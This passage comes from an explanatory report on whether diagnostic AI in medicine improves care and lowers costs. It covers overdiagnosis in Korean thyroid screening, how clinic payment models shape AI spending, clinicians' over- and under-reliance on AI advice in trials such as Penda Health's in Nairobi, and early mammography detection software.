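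In 2010, new Korean guidelines advised doctors not to take needle samples from lumps smaller than 5 mm unless there were other signs of cancer, and in 2014 some doctors publicly campaigned against screening. New cases fell by 43% between 2012 and 2015, and deaths did not rise.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, report a more worrying trend, with deaths per 1,000 patients per year rising from 0.76 among people diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Much of this increase would have happened even if no more people were dying. When doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, dangerous ones make up a larger share of those that remain. The rate of diagnosis fell by almost half after 2012, which alone could nearly double the death rate among patients. The study also followed the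 2018 patients for two years at most, and people whose cancer is advanced at diagnosis tend to die early. Kim and colleagues think doctors may be missing some high-risk patients, and their data don't include the stage of each cancer, so they can't rule this out.

Diagnoses have since risen again, and by 2023 thyroid cancer was once more the country's most common cancer, as Jung and Jung (2026) report in *Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea*.

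Ultrasound caused this surge without AI, but AI could make sensitive testing cheap for many other diseases. Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch, who co-wrote an influential study of the Korean case, warned in 2019 that faster reading of tissue samples would "only increase opportunities for overdiagnosis", Healthcare IT News reported. Software can also search for signs of disease in scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* cautions that this would produce many false positives, because most people scanned are at low risk.

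Thyroid cancer is an extreme case, though, and screening can still be useful when it leads to overdiagnosis. Mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer by about 20% to 30%, even though estimates of overdiagnosis range from about 10% to more than 50%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

### How AI could avoid these problems

Supporters of diagnostic AI reply that it can raise specificity as well as find more disease. In *The clinical value of artificial intelligence in assisting junior radiologists*, a study of thyroid ultrasound at three medical centres, junior radiologists using AI distinguished benign lumps from cancer about as well as senior radiologists did. That could spare many people a biopsy, but it would not prevent overdiagnosis, because a harmless cancer still looks like cancer under the microscope.

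More accurate AI can also rule disease out. The improved test in the example let the doctor leave 590 of 1,000 patients untreated. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's findings on low-risk emergency patients suggest that hospitals could also do less.

A more ambitious idea is to have AI predict which cancers are dangerous. Adamson and Welch propose training it to recognise a category between "cancer" and "not cancer". Doctors could then monitor patients in that group instead of operating at once. But training an AI to identify harmless tumours requires records of what happens to patients who go untreated, and such records are scarce when 93% of patients have surgery. Korean doctors now monitor more low-risk patients, which should provide some of the missing data.

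AI may help even when the doctor would have reached the same diagnosis later, because some diseases get worse while patients wait. This argument is strongest for emergencies such as stroke, where hours matter. But Sumant Ranji, in *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*, warns that speeding up one patient's diagnosis could delay everyone else's. If AI leads to more referrals for scans and the hospital doesn't add scanners, the queue gets longer.

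### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

A test-treatment trial could settle whether better diagnosis improves health, which more studies of accuracy won't do. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign patients to one of two tests, doctors treat them according to the results, and the researchers compare their health afterwards, as *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* describes. Such evidence is scarce for most tests in use, according to *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias*.

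These trials have to be large because most patients would get the same result, and so the same treatment, from either test. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* deals with a more efficient design, in which every patient has both tests and researchers randomise only those whose results conflict. If an AI and a radiologist disagreed about 5% of 20,000 scans, the trial would need to randomise only 1,000 patients. The design suits AI because software can read a scan that a radiologist has already read. It would miss some effects of routine AI use, such as clinics scanning more people.

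A cancer screening trial also has to follow participants for years after screening ends. The group screened with AI should have more cancers diagnosed at first. If the AI is finding dangerous cancers early, that group should later have fewer advanced cancers and fewer deaths, and the comparison group's total diagnoses should catch up as its cancers cause symptoms. If they never catch up, the extra diagnoses in the AI group are overdiagnosis.

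## The case that payment decides whether AI saves money

A trial can show whether patients do better with AI, but its cost findings may not apply to clinics that are paid differently. Some policy researchers therefore think that whether AI saves money depends more on how clinics are paid than on how accurate the AI is. In their view, the same AI can raise spending at a clinic that profits from giving more care and lower it at one that profits from giving less.

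### A workshop on high blood pressure

*Payment for Clinical AI*, a July 2026 report by PHTI, is the main statement of this argument. It came out of a May 2026 workshop for senior people from health systems, insurers, technology developers, investment firms, universities and federal agencies, who spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed to them. The report therefore collects informed opinion and doesn't measure AI's effect on spending. The developers and investors at the workshop would also gain from new ways to pay for AI.

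The workshop used high blood pressure as its example because the condition has effective treatments and an outcome that is easy to measure. Even so, fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control. Without AI, patients track their own readings and bring them to a visit, where a doctor adjusts the medication. With assistive AI, software monitors the readings between visits and drafts a dose change for the doctor to approve. Autonomous AI would adjust the dose with little clinician involvement.

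PHTI expects fee-for-service to inflate costs because its fees reflect a clinician's time and effort. A doctor can see only so many patients a day, which limits what a clinic can bill. Software has no such limit and can check another patient's readings at almost no cost. If insurers keep paying fees meant for a doctor's labour, a clinic could bill for far more services, each at a price well above its cost. The risk is smaller with assistive AI because a doctor still has to approve each change. But one clinician at the workshop complained that assistive AI "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians", who could spend that time on billable visits.

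### What a clinic does with 15 spare minutes

Suppose a clinic charges $100 for a 20-minute visit and AI shortens the visit to 15 minutes without changing its quality. The doctor can now see four patients an hour instead of three. Suppose also that the clinic costs $240 an hour to run and the software costs $5 a visit.

Under fee-for-service, the clinic bills $400 an hour instead of $300. After paying $20 for the software, it is $80 better off, and insurers pay $100 more.

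Under capitation, the clinic receives a fixed $100 for each of its three patients, however often they come. Suppose that under outcome-based payment, the insurer pays $150 for each patient whose blood pressure is under control and nothing for the others. If two of the three reach that target, the clinic again starts with $300. The table shows how its hourly profit depends on what it does with the spare 15 minutes.

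| Use of the 15 minutes | Fee-for-service | Capitation | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| See an existing patient again | +$80 | −$20 | +$130 if the visit gets the patient to the target, otherwise −$20 |
| Take on a new patient | +$80 | +$80 | +$80 on average |
| Cut paid hours | +$45 | +$45 | +$45 |
| Leave the time unused | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |

All three payment methods reward a clinic for treating more people. They differ only when an existing patient comes back. Fee-for-service rewards that visit whether or not the patient needs it, capitation penalises it, and outcome-based payment rewards it only if it helps the patient.

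The insurer doesn't pay less in any of these cases. To save money, it has to lower the price it pays per visit. At $80 a visit, four visits would earn the clinic the same profit as three did before, and the insurer would pay $320 for four visits instead of $300 for three. If the lower price applied only to visits that used AI, the clinic would stop using AI if that price fell below $80. Workshop participants also warned that a low fee for AI-assisted care could deter clinics from adopting AI.

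Fee-for-service can also deter clinics from using AI at all. Some doctors bill by time, so a shorter visit earns them less. At $5 a minute, the four 15-minute visits would bring in the original $300, and the clinic would be $20 an hour worse off after paying for the software. Sharif Vakili, a physician at Stanford, and colleagues therefore propose paying doctors for the complexity of care, so that a doctor who finishes faster earns the same, according to HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026).

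### Why savings go missing

When AI saves time, it saves money only if someone cuts staff hours or prices. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doubts that hospitals will do so. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he says that if AI saved his doctors a few minutes a day, UCSF would probably keep the gain, perhaps by adding one patient to each doctor's daily schedule.

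Studies of AI scribes, which write a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit, suggest what happens to the time AI saves. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* found that a scribe saved a median of 2.4 minutes of record-keeping per appointment, or 48 minutes over 20 appointments. But clinicians did no less record-keeping after hours, so they seem to have spent the saved time on other work during the day. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* followed 1,565 physicians and found that those who adopted a scribe had 0.8 more visits a week than those who didn't, and billed slightly more per visit. An extra 0.8 visits a week is far less than the extra visit an hour in the worked example, so the example probably overstates how much today's tools would speed up most clinics.

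Savings are also lost when the organisation that buys the AI isn't the one that benefits. If a hospital's AI correctly finds that a patient with back pain doesn't need a $1,000 scan, the insurer saves $1,000 that the hospital would have earned. *A misread MRI led to my spine surgeries* (Reber, 2026) argues that hospitals are therefore unlikely to adopt AI that flags needless scans. Nick Reber runs Garner Health, which sells employers tools for steering patients to better and cheaper doctors, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. His company's data show that back-pain patients who have a scan before trying treatments such as physiotherapy are more than twice as likely to have surgery. Patients with worse pain may be more likely to have both an early scan and surgery, so the scans may not explain the whole difference.

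Some savings come years later. Controlling a patient's blood pressure may prevent a stroke a decade from now, when someone else insures the patient. But the clinic has to pay for the software, retrain its staff and reorganise its work straight away.

PHTI thinks capitation and performance bonuses are too weak to drive adoption, partly because of these delays. Most clinics also have contracts with several insurers that pay in different ways. Using AI to replace visits would save a clinic money on its capitated patients but reduce its income from the rest, and running a separate system for each group is impractical. Even if spending falls, it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from the AI rather than from everything else the clinic did for the same patients.

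Workshop participants favoured paying for results, at a rate that starts high enough to encourage adoption and falls once the tools are widely used. An insurer could also hold back part of the payment until patients improve, as Medicare began doing in a trial programme in July 2026. PHTI acknowledges that this works only if the outcome can be measured and clearly attributed to the treatment, which is difficult in primary care, where patients often have several conditions and doctors.

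Paying for results may be even harder for diagnosis. Blood pressure is a convenient example because every patient has a number that treatment should lower. Most people who have a screening scan are healthy and will show no measurable improvement, even if the AI reads every scan correctly. An insurer could pay for each cancer found, but that would reward overdiagnosis.

### The patient or the budget

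Wachter thinks AI will affect spending mostly through the decisions it shapes. Doctors' pay is a modest share of US health spending, but doctors decide which tests to order, which drugs to prescribe and whom to admit, and those decisions account for most of the spending. *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (Wachter, 2026) argues that most of these decisions have several defensible answers. Somebody therefore has to choose whether an AI recommends what is best for the individual patient or what makes the best use of a shared budget.

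One of his examples is a 45-year-old man with a week of back pain and no warning signs of serious disease. Guidelines advise against an MRI scan, which is far more likely to produce a false alarm than to find a real problem. But a hospital that earns money from scans, or fears a lawsuit, could set up its AI to recommend one anyway.

A treatment that works but costs too much is a harder case. Wachter imagines an Alzheimer's drug that slows the disease by several months and costs $250,000 a year. An AI designed to do everything possible for each patient would recommend it every time, which he says would put society "on a path toward bankruptcy". An AI designed around cost-effectiveness would advise against a drug that helps, and he expects people would be talking about "AI death panels" within a week. More accuracy can't resolve this, because even if an AI could predict exactly how many months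 the drug would give a patient, someone would still have to decide whether they were worth the price.

Insurers have the opposite incentive to hospitals under fee-for-service. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that patients are suing UnitedHealth, a large US insurer, alleging that it used a predictive tool instead of physicians to decide when to stop paying for rehabilitation. UnitedHealth denies using the tool for coverage decisions.

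Wachter proposes having the AI show doctors several options and the trade-offs of each, according to Owens and Bettelheim. That would make it harder to hide a financial motive in a recommendation, but it wouldn't remove the motive, because the doctor may still work for a hospital that profits from the most expensive option.

### Organisations that gain from lower spending

If payment decides the result, organisations that gain from lower spending should be eager to use AI that lowers it. Accountable care organisations are groups of US hospitals and doctors that take responsibility for the quality and cost of care for a set of patients. Many still bill fee-for-service but keep a share of the savings if spending stays below a target. In a survey of 276 organisations with such contracts, only a third used digital tools for a common chronic condition. PHTI cites this as a sign that adoption is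 slow even where incentives are best.

That survey, reported in *Provision of Digital Health Technologies for Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* (Miller-Rosales, Morden and colleagues, 2023), is weak evidence about diagnostic AI. It covered tools for opioid addiction, such as online therapy and virtual support groups, and the answers were collected between October 2021 and June 2022. It also had no comparison group without accountable care contracts, so it can't show whether these contracts speed up or slow adoption.

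More recent survey data suggest that payment schemes tied to quality or cost speed up hospitals' adoption of AI. In *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Chen and Yan (2026) found that hospitals in accountable care organisations were 18 to 22 percentage points more likely than others to use predictive software and generative AI both inside and outside their electronic records in 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used the same survey but counted any use of AI. They found a gap of only 5 to 7 points between hospitals in such payment schemes and other hospitals. Unlike Chen and Yan, they adjusted for the company that supplied each hospital's records system, one of the strongest predictors of AI use.

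Neither study shows that the payment contracts caused the difference, or that hospitals used AI to save money. The most common use was writing up visits, at 73% of hospitals, while 55% used AI to help interpret medical images and 45% used it to generate or suggest billing codes. A hospital could therefore count as an adopter because its AI helps it bill for more.

PHTI director Caroline Pearson calls the slow uptake of AI by accountable care organisations "a bit of a mystery" in Shryock's *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (2026). Her explanation is that a hospital paid by fee-for-service can buy AI simply to raise revenue, while an accountable care organisation must be confident that AI improves health and lowers total spending, and has not found the evidence convincing. If she is right, payment reform alone won't be enough, because a clinic paid for results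 has no reason to buy a tool that doesn't improve them.

*Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* gives a more optimistic view of the contracts that already exist. Under a bundled payment, for example, a hospital receives one sum for a whole episode of care, such as an operation and recovery. If AI prevents a complication, the hospital keeps the money it would have spent on treating it.

AI for billing and claims has spread faster than AI for clinical care. PHTI attributes this to payment, but regulation may also explain part of it. Pearson told Owens that administrative uses are profitable and "are not regulated" (*The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*, 2026). Clinical AI might have spread more slowly even if it were equally profitable.

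### When extra care is worth paying for

Higher spending can be worthwhile. In the worked example, insurers pay $100 more an hour under fee-for-service, but a fourth patient sees a doctor. Many Americans have uncontrolled high blood pressure, so that visit could well prevent a stroke. The visit would then be cost-effective even though it didn't save money.

Pearson told Shryock that seeing more patients would be "great". Her concern is that AI will increase the revenue from each visit without more patients getting care or anyone getting healthier. ASPE's *Producing Health* similarly argues for judging health policy partly by whether it expands the capacity to provide care. In *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, Kocher, Zhao and Duffy expect AI to raise spending in the short to medium term while substantially improving access and quality, though they describe their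 analysis as a thought exercise.

A first appointment for someone with untreated high blood pressure can add $100 to the bill, and so can an unnecessary check-up for someone whose treatment is working. A rise in the number of visits therefore can't show whether AI is wasting money. Researchers would need to know who had the extra visits and whether those patients' health improved.

### Competition and cheaper AI

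Some people expect competition to lower costs without a new payment model. Reber argues that an imaging centre with the latest AI and a small team of radiologists could charge a tiny fraction of hospital prices. He says hardly anyone builds one because most patients who need an MRI scan reach that year's deductible, the amount they must pay before insurance covers most of the bill. A cheap scan and an expensive one then cost them about the same, so they go where their doctor sends them. He wants employers and government programmes to give patients information about quality and a reason to choose cheaper care. AEI's *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* makes a similar proposal, in which workers who choose cheaper care would get lower premiums and smaller bills. Both proposals still depend on payment, but they change what patients pay instead of how doctors are paid.

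Competition between insurers could also pass savings on to patients. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) notes that administrative AI is unlikely to give any one insurer an advantage, because they are all pursuing the same efficiencies. In a competitive market, premiums should then fall, since every insurer could afford to charge less. Kocher and colleagues are doubtful because a few large companies dominate many US hospital and insurance markets. Chen and Yan expected hospitals facing less competition to use less AI, but found no consistent link. They didn't study prices, so competition could still affect whether patients share in the savings.

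Falling AI prices may not lower medical bills either. Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, compares AI to prescription drugs in an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute. Another dose of a drug often costs little to make, but manufacturers charge as much as buyers will pay. If the software in the clinic example were free, the clinic's profit would rise by $20 an hour, and insurers would still pay $400 for the four visits.

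Patients could avoid those prices by using AI outside the health system. Wachter imagines a choice between a psychiatrist at $300 an hour and an AI at $20 a month, and says the question will be whether the AI is good enough. Shaywitz (2026), in *Can AI-Powered Consumer Health Break Medicine's Destructive Spiral?*, sees a remarkable opportunity for technology to improve care, but almost no chance that it will do so within the current system. Consumer AI could save the most where patients need only advice. If it tells someone to get a scan, they will still have to get it from a clinic at the usual price.

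## Whether clinicians act on the AI's better diagnosis

Most diagnostic AI assists clinicians, so a better diagnosis affects a patient's care only if a clinician acts on it. Clinicians can ignore the AI when it is right or follow it when it is wrong, and either mistake reduces the benefit of a more accurate AI.

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 75 of 100 cases right and an AI gets 90. Both are right in 70 cases and both are wrong in five. Of the other 25 cases, only the AI is right in 20 and only the doctor is right in five. A doctor who always knew which answer to believe would get 95 right. But a doctor who adopted the AI's answer in 30% of those 25 cases, without being able to tell good advice from bad, would gain six cases and lose 1.5, for a total of 79.5. That is 4.5 more than the doctor alone and 10.5 fewer than the AI alone.

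### Experts who gained nothing from AI

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with a similar result. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final answer and the next steps. Graders scored these responses without knowing which group the physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

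We can't tell from the trial why the physicians didn't benefit. Goh and colleagues refined their own prompt over several rounds, and suggest that training physicians to write prompts might help. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The marking scheme rewarded thorough answers as well as correct diagnoses, so GPT-4's 92% score may overstate its advantage in diagnosis itself.

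A larger experiment with radiologists comes closer to an explanation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease for some X-rays but not others, and the patient's clinical history for some but not others. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, which is a good standard but not proof of what each patient had.

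The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. They moved their own estimates closer to the AI's, narrowing the gap by 18%. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident that disease was absent and less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy. Radiologists were about 4% slower when they had the AI's estimates.

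Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray. The statistical model behind this finding uses log odds, where the odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before)

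A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would give the AI's evidence and their own view a weight of 1 each, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that their own view didn't already reflect. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own view, and they behaved as if all the AI's evidence were new.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a faint shadow on an X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate to 25%. If the AI also estimates 25% because of the same shadow, it adds no new information and the radiologist should stay at 25%, but with these weights would go up to about 34%. If the AI instead estimates 50% because of something the radiologist overlooked, the correct combined estimate is 75%, but the radiologist would reach only about 40%. The same habits can therefore cause a false alarm in one patient and a missed disease in another.

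*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people give AI advice too little weight. But the AI in the radiology experiment dates from 2019, and underweighting AI advice does more harm as AI becomes more accurate.

### Wrong advice and too many alerts

In other experiments, people trusted AI too much. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Real products are wrong far less often, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the drop would probably be smaller in practice.

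An AI's failure to flag a cancer can also mislead clinicians. In an experiment with ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that the image was normal. In another experiment, physicians given wrong advice did about as badly when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI, so the problem isn't peculiar to AI.

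Frequent false alarms may lead clinicians to dismiss every alert. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model to predict sepsis before independent researchers had tested it. When they did, they found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of cases. A nurse or doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily tell that a model performs this badly.

Clinicians' trust in AI also changes as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%, though some still rejected half. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' death rate didn't change. The drop in rejections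 could mean that the radiologists learned the AI was usually right, or that they stopped checking.

### Later experiments with LLMs

Some later trials were more favourable to AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on five cases about how to manage a patient. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

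Trainees seem to gain more. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, trainee radiologists diagnosed brain tumours correctly in 48.0% of cases before seeing an LLM's suggestions and 58.8% afterwards. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students using an LLM were more accurate than either the students or the LLM alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

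*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the format of the AI's advice also had a large effect on physicians' accuracy in reading radiology cases. A standard LLM answer raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

These results show that Goh and colleagues' finding doesn't hold for every task or every user. But the results come from test cases, where a clinician has time to read the advice and no patient is waiting.

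### The Penda Health study in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of these clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the 106 clinicians access to AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes during a visit.

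Penda had to work hard to get clinicians to use the AI. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means there is no concern, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem and stays until the clinician acknowledges it.

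The software's timing, alert threshold and speed all mattered. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed too many red alerts about incomplete histories, so Penda raised the threshold for them. When the software became slow in busy clinics, engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

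Even so, in the first weeks 35% to 40% of visits in the AI group ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software generated alerts but didn't show them. Penda then had respected clinicians coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

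A panel of 108 physicians reviewed notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. They found errors less often in the AI group, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

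After coaching began, the AI group had one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These gains are large partly because errors were common. Judging from the same figures, clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

It is less clear that patients benefited. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered. Patients' reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

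One patient in each group died after a visit in which the software had generated red alerts. The clinician in the comparison group couldn't see the alerts, and the clinician in the AI group may not have seen them either, because the pop-ups weren't yet reliable.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without it. A clinic paid per visit would lose income if its visits ran a quarter longer.

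OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. A bigger concern is that the reviewers saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

### Better notes without clearly healthier patients

A randomised trial at Penda then measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large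 benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

Reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI, and were more likely to call the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But clinicians often didn't follow the tool's advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%, and the panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results may reflect ordinary use better than the earlier study's. However, Penda had introduced the first version of AI Consult in 2024, so clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from it.

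The LLM cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. The tool may therefore have covered its running costs, though this excludes the cost of building and maintaining it. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so using AI may not always mean longer visits, as it did in the first study.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of judging care from notes. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers with less training than a doctor examined patients, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading an LLM's feedback. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, and in 95% of visits they said the LLM had helped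 them provide better care. The doctors found mistakes in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones.

In a selected group of 59 patients, academic physicians who read only the records thought the LLM had cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined these patients saw a drop of 4 points, which could be chance. If reviewers in Nairobi were as generous to the LLM as the academics, the first Penda study overstated the benefit. But the academics may have been right about some patients. Much of the disagreement was about people with high blood pressure, and the treating physicians may have given less weight to harm that was years away.

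The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. About 53% of the LLM's recommendations would have brought a plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the workers adopted, so their judgement added little. Some of the bad advice resulted from incomplete notes, but when Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physicians' own notes, it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan further from the physician's.

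### Losing skill after using AI

Clinicians who get used to AI may become worse at working without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. It compared colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to spot polyps. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

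A drop of a fifth in three months would be worrying if AI caused it, but nobody randomly assigned the endoscopists to use AI, and other things may have changed between the two periods. For example, patients examined without AI in the second period may have been at lower risk. Adjusting for recorded differences didn't remove the drop, but it can't account for unrecorded ones. The study also can't show whether the endoscopists would have recovered with practice.

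In the first Penda study, by contrast, clinicians seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. Over the study's 11 weeks, the share of visits in which the software's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the comparison group. But the AI group still had the tool, so the study doesn't show how they would have done if Penda had taken it away. Feedback that explains a mistake might teach more than a box drawn around a polyp, but no study has compared them directly.

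### Training, separate cases and autonomous use

Training is the obvious remedy, and Penda's coaching is the best evidence that it can get clinicians to respond to alerts. Teaching them to recognise bad advice may be harder. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received LLM advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

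Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the work instead. The AI would handle X-rays on which it is confident, and radiologists would read the rest, usually without seeing its estimate. In their data, the AI alone did better than radiologists using AI when it was confident that disease was absent, while radiologists did better than the AI when it was unsure. Trials of AI triage for mammograms have tested a related idea. But this approach depends on the AI's confidence being justified at each hospital, and poor performance can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did with the sepsis model. Agarwal and colleagues also calculate that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists learned to combine its estimates correctly with their own judgment.

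A further step is to let the AI diagnose without a doctor, as some eye screening already does. In the example at the start of this section, the AI alone gets 90 cases right and the doctor with AI gets 79.5, so the doctor's review costs money and makes the results worse, but only if the AI is as accurate on real patients as on test cases. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for unsupervised diagnosis, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the information that GPT-4 received. The Nigerian results are another reason for caution. Newer models are more accurate than the ones in these studies, which strengthens the case for autonomous use, but they still can't use a symptom that nobody asked the patient about.

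### How to settle the question

A trial could compare clinicians alone, clinicians with AI, cases divided between clinicians and AI, and, where that is safe enough, AI alone. Clinicians would record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice, as in Nigeria. Researchers could then count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. They would rely on someone who had examined the patient, or on a later test result, to determine which decision was right.

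The trial would also need enough patients who could benefit. In the Nairobi trial, only about 2% of treatments failed, and later simulations suggested that measuring a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial in sicker patients could be far smaller. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5% takes about 22,000 patients, while detecting a fall from 20% to 15% takes about 1,800. Both numbers would be higher if researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

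To test for loss of skill, the trial could run for a year or more and have every clinician work without AI for a few randomly chosen weeks. If clinicians who normally used AI did worse in those weeks than those who never had it, hospitals would need a plan for when the software fails.

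## Breast cancer screening: cancers found, reading time and cost

The strongest evidence that diagnostic AI improves care comes from breast screening. In a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found more cancers and did far less reading. One reason for caution is that US clinics adopted earlier software for reading mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, and large studies later found it didn't help.

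### The older software that Medicare paid for

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998, after promising results on test images. The software marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist decided whether they needed follow-up. Few clinics used it until Congress required Medicare to cover it in 2000. Its use rose from 4.8% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003, when Medicare paid $19.13 a scan for it, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*. Health Imaging's *CAD costs, use on the rise* reports that use later reached nearly 80% and that Medicare spent almost $300 million on CAD between 2001 and 2009. Medicare paid the fee whether or not the software changed the diagnosis, so clinics had a reason to buy it before anyone knew how well it worked in practice.

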